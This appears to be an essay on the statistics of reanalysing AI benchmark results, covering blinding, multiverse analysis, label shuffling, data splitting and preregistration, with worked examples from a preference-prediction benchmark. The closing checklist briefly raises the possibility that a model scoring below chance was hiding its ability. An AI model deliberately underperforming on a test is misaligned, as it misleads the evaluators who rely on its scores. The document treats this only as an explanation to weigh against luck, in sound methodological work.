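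Renaming the groups hides only the direction of the effect. If group A is far ahead, an analyst who hopes to find a difference can still see which exclusions widen the gap. Shuffling the labels also hides the size of the effect, but it prevents her from spotting a problem that affects only one group.

Misreadings caused 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues classified. If someone suspects that parts of the TASTE answer key rest on misreadings, new researchers should re-mark all 92 pairs, including those Fable 5 got right, without seeing the key or any model's answers.

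People who evaluate AI can also hide which model produced each piece of work. The human experts in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) ranked the work of AI agents without being told which model had produced it. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, just as long answers might have revealed which people used GPT-4 in OpenAI's study.

Blinding also comes too late for an analyst who already knows the results, as is usual after a null result. She can hand the decisions to someone who doesn't know the results. But that person can still choose a bad rule, so the reasons for the choice matter even when the analysis is blind.

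### Run the other defensible analyses

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists every decision between the raw data and the result, along with the reasonable options for each, and runs every combination that makes sense. When Steegen and colleagues applied this to the study that linked fertility to women's politics, the p-values varied widely with choices such as which days counted as fertile.

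Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) add a graph and a test in *Specification curve analysis*. They sort the estimates from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve. Marks below the curve show which options produced each estimate, so readers can see if, for instance, all the large estimates come from one way of removing outliers. They then test whether the curve as a whole is stronger than the same analyses would produce if there were no effect. The test can use, for example, the median estimate or the share of analyses that are significant in the predicted direction. When they examined the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, only a small share of more than 1,700 reasonable analyses gave a significant effect.

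For TASTE, an analyst might consider three sets of pairs, three ways of handling the prompts, two ways of wording the question, two rules for refusals, and whether to add examples. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 analyses for each model, or 1,368 for all 19. If a model never refuses, the refusal rule makes no difference, so half of its 72 analyses are duplicates, which the analyst should remove.

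Some of the options are more tempting than they should be:

| Change | Effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 63 pairs where most comparison researchers backed the key | Fable 5 rises to 64% | Human agreement becomes 100% by selection |
| Drop the four proposals that appear most often | Fable 5 scores 62% and humans 70%, on 52 pairs | The standard error rises to 6.9 points |
| Ask for the model's own preference instead of a prediction of the researcher's | Claude Opus 5 rises from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5 | This asks a different question |
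| Add examples of researchers' past judgements | Moonshot's Kimi K3 rises from 59% to 66% | Models often used crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked |
| Remove the scoring guide | Fable 5 falls to 46% | The researchers had the guide |

Dropping the contested pairs avoids marking a model against a doubtful key. It makes Fable 5 look better compared with chance, but widens the gap to human researchers from 17 points to 36, because it removes the pairs on which humans disagreed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which describes a test of AI models' judgement in long tasks, reports a similarly flattering figure. Reviewers supported the answer key in 170 of 172 judgements (98.8%), but only after the researchers had left out responses with no clear preference. One of the test's filters kept a question only if every AI judge agreed with the key, so the judges' full agreement on the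 released questions was guaranteed.

Selecting cases by disagreement can be sensible if it suits the question. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* compared two automated judges to find out which was closer to human taste. It used tasks on which the judges disagreed, since tasks on which they agreed could not help answer that question.

Dropping the four most common proposals is easier to defend, because each appears in ten pairs and one odd judgement can decide all ten. Baig and colleagues had already limited each proposal to ten pairs, which cut the test from 166 pairs to 92. They describe this limit as a judgement call. When they removed surplus pairs at random, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%. Reporting this range shows readers that the 77% depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

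A multiverse analysis can mislead because its summary depends on which analyses the analyst includes. Suppose 9 of 12 defensible analyses are significant (75%). A critic adds 36 analyses that could hardly detect the effect, such as tests on tiny subgroups, and two of them are significant. The share falls to 11 of 48, or 23%, although the original 12 results haven't changed. An enthusiast can raise the share by adding near-copies of a significant analysis. The analyst should therefore give a reason for each option, ideally before running anything, and show how much each decision changes the estimate. Partial pooling can then combine related outcomes, but it doesn't show which analyses are sensible.

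### Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search

When an analyst has tried many analyses, the best result should meet a stricter standard than the result of a single test. She can find that standard by repeating the whole search on data from which she has removed the link she is looking for. In a randomised experiment, she shuffles the group labels, reruns every analysis and records the smallest p-value, and she repeats this thousands of times. If *N* is the number of shuffles, and *b* is the number whose smallest p-value was no larger than the smallest from the real data, the corrected p-value is (*b* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1).

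The coin-toss volunteer got 32 of her 50 afternoon tosses right, which gave p = 0.03. Suppose the experimenter had tested all 100 tosses, then the morning and afternoon tosses separately. If the experimenter replaced the coin results with random ones and repeated all three tests, many times over, at least one test would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 7% of the time. The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.07.

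The same reasoning weakens the evidence from TASTE's best score. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right, and the best score would average just under 60%. The 19 published scores also vary about as much as guesses would, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points against an expected 5.2. A ranking based on these scores is therefore very weak evidence of which model is the better judge.

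Shuffling is better than a formula that assumes the models guess independently, because real models don't. The analyst shuffles the answer key but not the models' answers, which preserves any agreement among the models. The more they agree, the less often any of them will get a high score by luck.

She must also treat pairs that share a proposal as linked. If a model overrates one of the four common proposals, it may get all ten of that proposal's pairs wrong, much as the professional astrologers' answers depended on the same 12 people. So for each common proposal she should toss one coin and reverse either all ten of its entries in the key or none. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for TASTE rises from 5.2 points to about 7.7, and Fable 5's score is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. The 0.3 is illustrative, but reversing each entry separately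 would ignore any such correlation.

Shuffling can account only for analyses that the analyst lists and can run again. If she looked at a graph and decided that one subgroup was interesting, a computer can't repeat that decision on the shuffled data. Shuffling also doesn't correct a biased measurement or a badly chosen sample.

### Confirm on data the search did not use

If no new data are available, the analyst can split the existing data before she begins. She explores one part freely, writes down a single prediction, and tests it once on the other. If the two parts are independent, the p-value from the second has its usual meaning, however many analyses she tried on the first. Austin and colleagues split the population of Ontario this way, though they tested 24 predictions instead of one.

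Splitting the data reduces statistical power. If the volunteer's true hit rate is 60%, a one-sided test on 50 tosses detects it only 34% of the time, compared with 62% for all 100. The analyst also has to fix the split in advance and keep to it, because someone who dislikes the result could otherwise split the data again.

TASTE is too small to split well into two parts. Pairs that share a proposal, or that contain proposals from the same prompt, should stay in the same part. However, 74 of the 92 pairs combine two different prompts, and if the analyst divides the prompts at random, about half of those 74 will have one prompt in each part. She would have to discard them, leaving about 28 pairs in each part. If the true accuracy were 60%, a one-sided test on 28 pairs would detect it only about a quarter of the time, while a test on all 92 would detect it 56% of the time.

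Splitting the data could also have helped Baig and colleagues choose their rules for selecting pairs (strong confidence, scores after discussion, and a gap of at least two points). They justify these rules by showing that they give high agreement between researchers. Of the 24 combinations of such rules they compared, the two used for TASTE have the highest agreement, at 79% for different-prompt pairs and 83% for same-prompt pairs. If they chose the rules because of these figures, the estimate of 77% for human performance is probably a little too high. They could have chosen the rules on some prompts and estimated agreement on the others.

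A proper test of the 69% result needs new pairs. The plan would name one model, its settings and the 50% accuracy it has to beat. The primary outcome would be the model's accuracy on different-prompt pairs with the prompts shown. The plan would also set rules for ties and refusals, and allow each proposal to appear only once. If the true accuracy is 69%, about 55 pairs would give a one-sided test a 90% chance of success. But 69% is probably too high, because it is the best of several figures. A true accuracy of 62% would require about 145 pairs, and therefore 290 proposals.

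In TASTE, four researchers each spent about half an hour on every set of three proposals, including discussion. At that rate, judging 290 proposals would take nearly 200 researcher-hours, or more if some judgements failed the rules on confidence and score gaps. Baig and colleagues also collected judgements on 24 additional prompts, but they consider these lower in quality because researchers agreed much less. A null result from using them as a second sample would therefore be hard to interpret.

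### New runs, old questions

Running an AI model again costs far less than recruiting more people, but it doesn't add new questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of 92 questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A single run has a standard error of 5.1 points. Ten runs reduce it to 3.4, but no number of runs can reduce it below 3.1, because the sample still has only 92 questions. Asking 920 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.6. Wang's rerun shows how newer models handle these 92 pairs, but not whether the pairs are typical.

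A new test can also measure something different. In *TasteVal* (2026), people with relevant research experience directed experiments that an AI model coded, and the best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. A model's result against that baseline can neither confirm nor contradict its score on TASTE, because running a series of experiments and predicting which proposal a researcher prefers are different skills.

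A developer may also update a model, withdraw it or send some questions to another one. The analyst should record the exact version, date and settings, keep every answer, and run old and new models together while both are available. Once a model is withdrawn, she can re-mark its saved answers but can't collect new ones.

Refusals can affect scores as much as ability does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues handled refusals with a fixed rule. They used Fable 5's answer with the proposals in the other order, or failing that its answer at lower effort, or failing that another model's answer. The rule affected only 9 of 184 results, so it can't have changed much.

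Dropping the affected questions can also leave models scored on different sets of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's model led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. The OpenAI model's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that triggered a fallback model. If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on the 113, its average over all 122 could be anywhere from 46% to 54%, a range wider than the reported lead. The comparison would be fairer on the 113 tasks that both models completed.

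### Preregistration and reporting standards

Many AI evaluations don't give readers enough information to make these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical shortcomings. Baig and colleagues do better than most by warning that the models are hard to rank because each one's interval spans about 10 points either way.

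Nobody appears to have counted how many AI evaluations have a preregistered plan. Active Site's laboratory trial had one. The TASTE paper's reproducibility statement describes the methods in detail but mentions no plan made before the results.

Some voluntary reporting standards now exist, but they can't replace a plan made before the results are known. In *STREAM*, a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number of runs and the uncertainty, and to explain what results would have changed their conclusion. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that covers analysis and reporting as well as the tests themselves.

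Corrections to published reports also need dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who quotes the card can see that the warning came later. When a number changes, the log should give both the old and new figures.

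### Reporting a post-hoc finding

A report should give the original result first, then the new one, the number of alternatives and the reason for caution. For the 69% result, it could read:

> Our main result is that Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs (95% interval roughly 50% to 70%). In a comparison we chose after seeing the results, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts when it could see the prompts (one-sided p = 0.0008). We could have picked any of 76 such comparisons (19 models, two kinds of pair and two versions of the question), and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.06. Some proposals appear in several pairs, so the true p-value is probably higher. Fable 5 scored 61% on the same pairs with the prompts hidden. We regard this as a reason to run a new test with new proposals.

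Readers of someone else's reanalysis can check for several signs of trouble, often without the raw data:

- The original result is missing, or appears only in a footnote or appendix.
- The number of cases differs between the things being compared, and the report doesn't explain why.
- A cut-off has no stated reason, or differs from the one the same team used before.
- Reviewers looked for mistakes only among the failures, or only among the passes.
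- The report gives a p-value for the favoured analysis but doesn't say how many others the analyst ran.
- One subgroup shows an effect and another doesn't, but nobody has tested the difference between them.
- A "replication" reuses the same people, questions or answer key.
- The explanation would have fitted the opposite result equally well. A score below chance on TASTE, for instance, could lead one reader to suspect poor judgement and another to suspect that the model was hiding its ability, when the cause may be luck.
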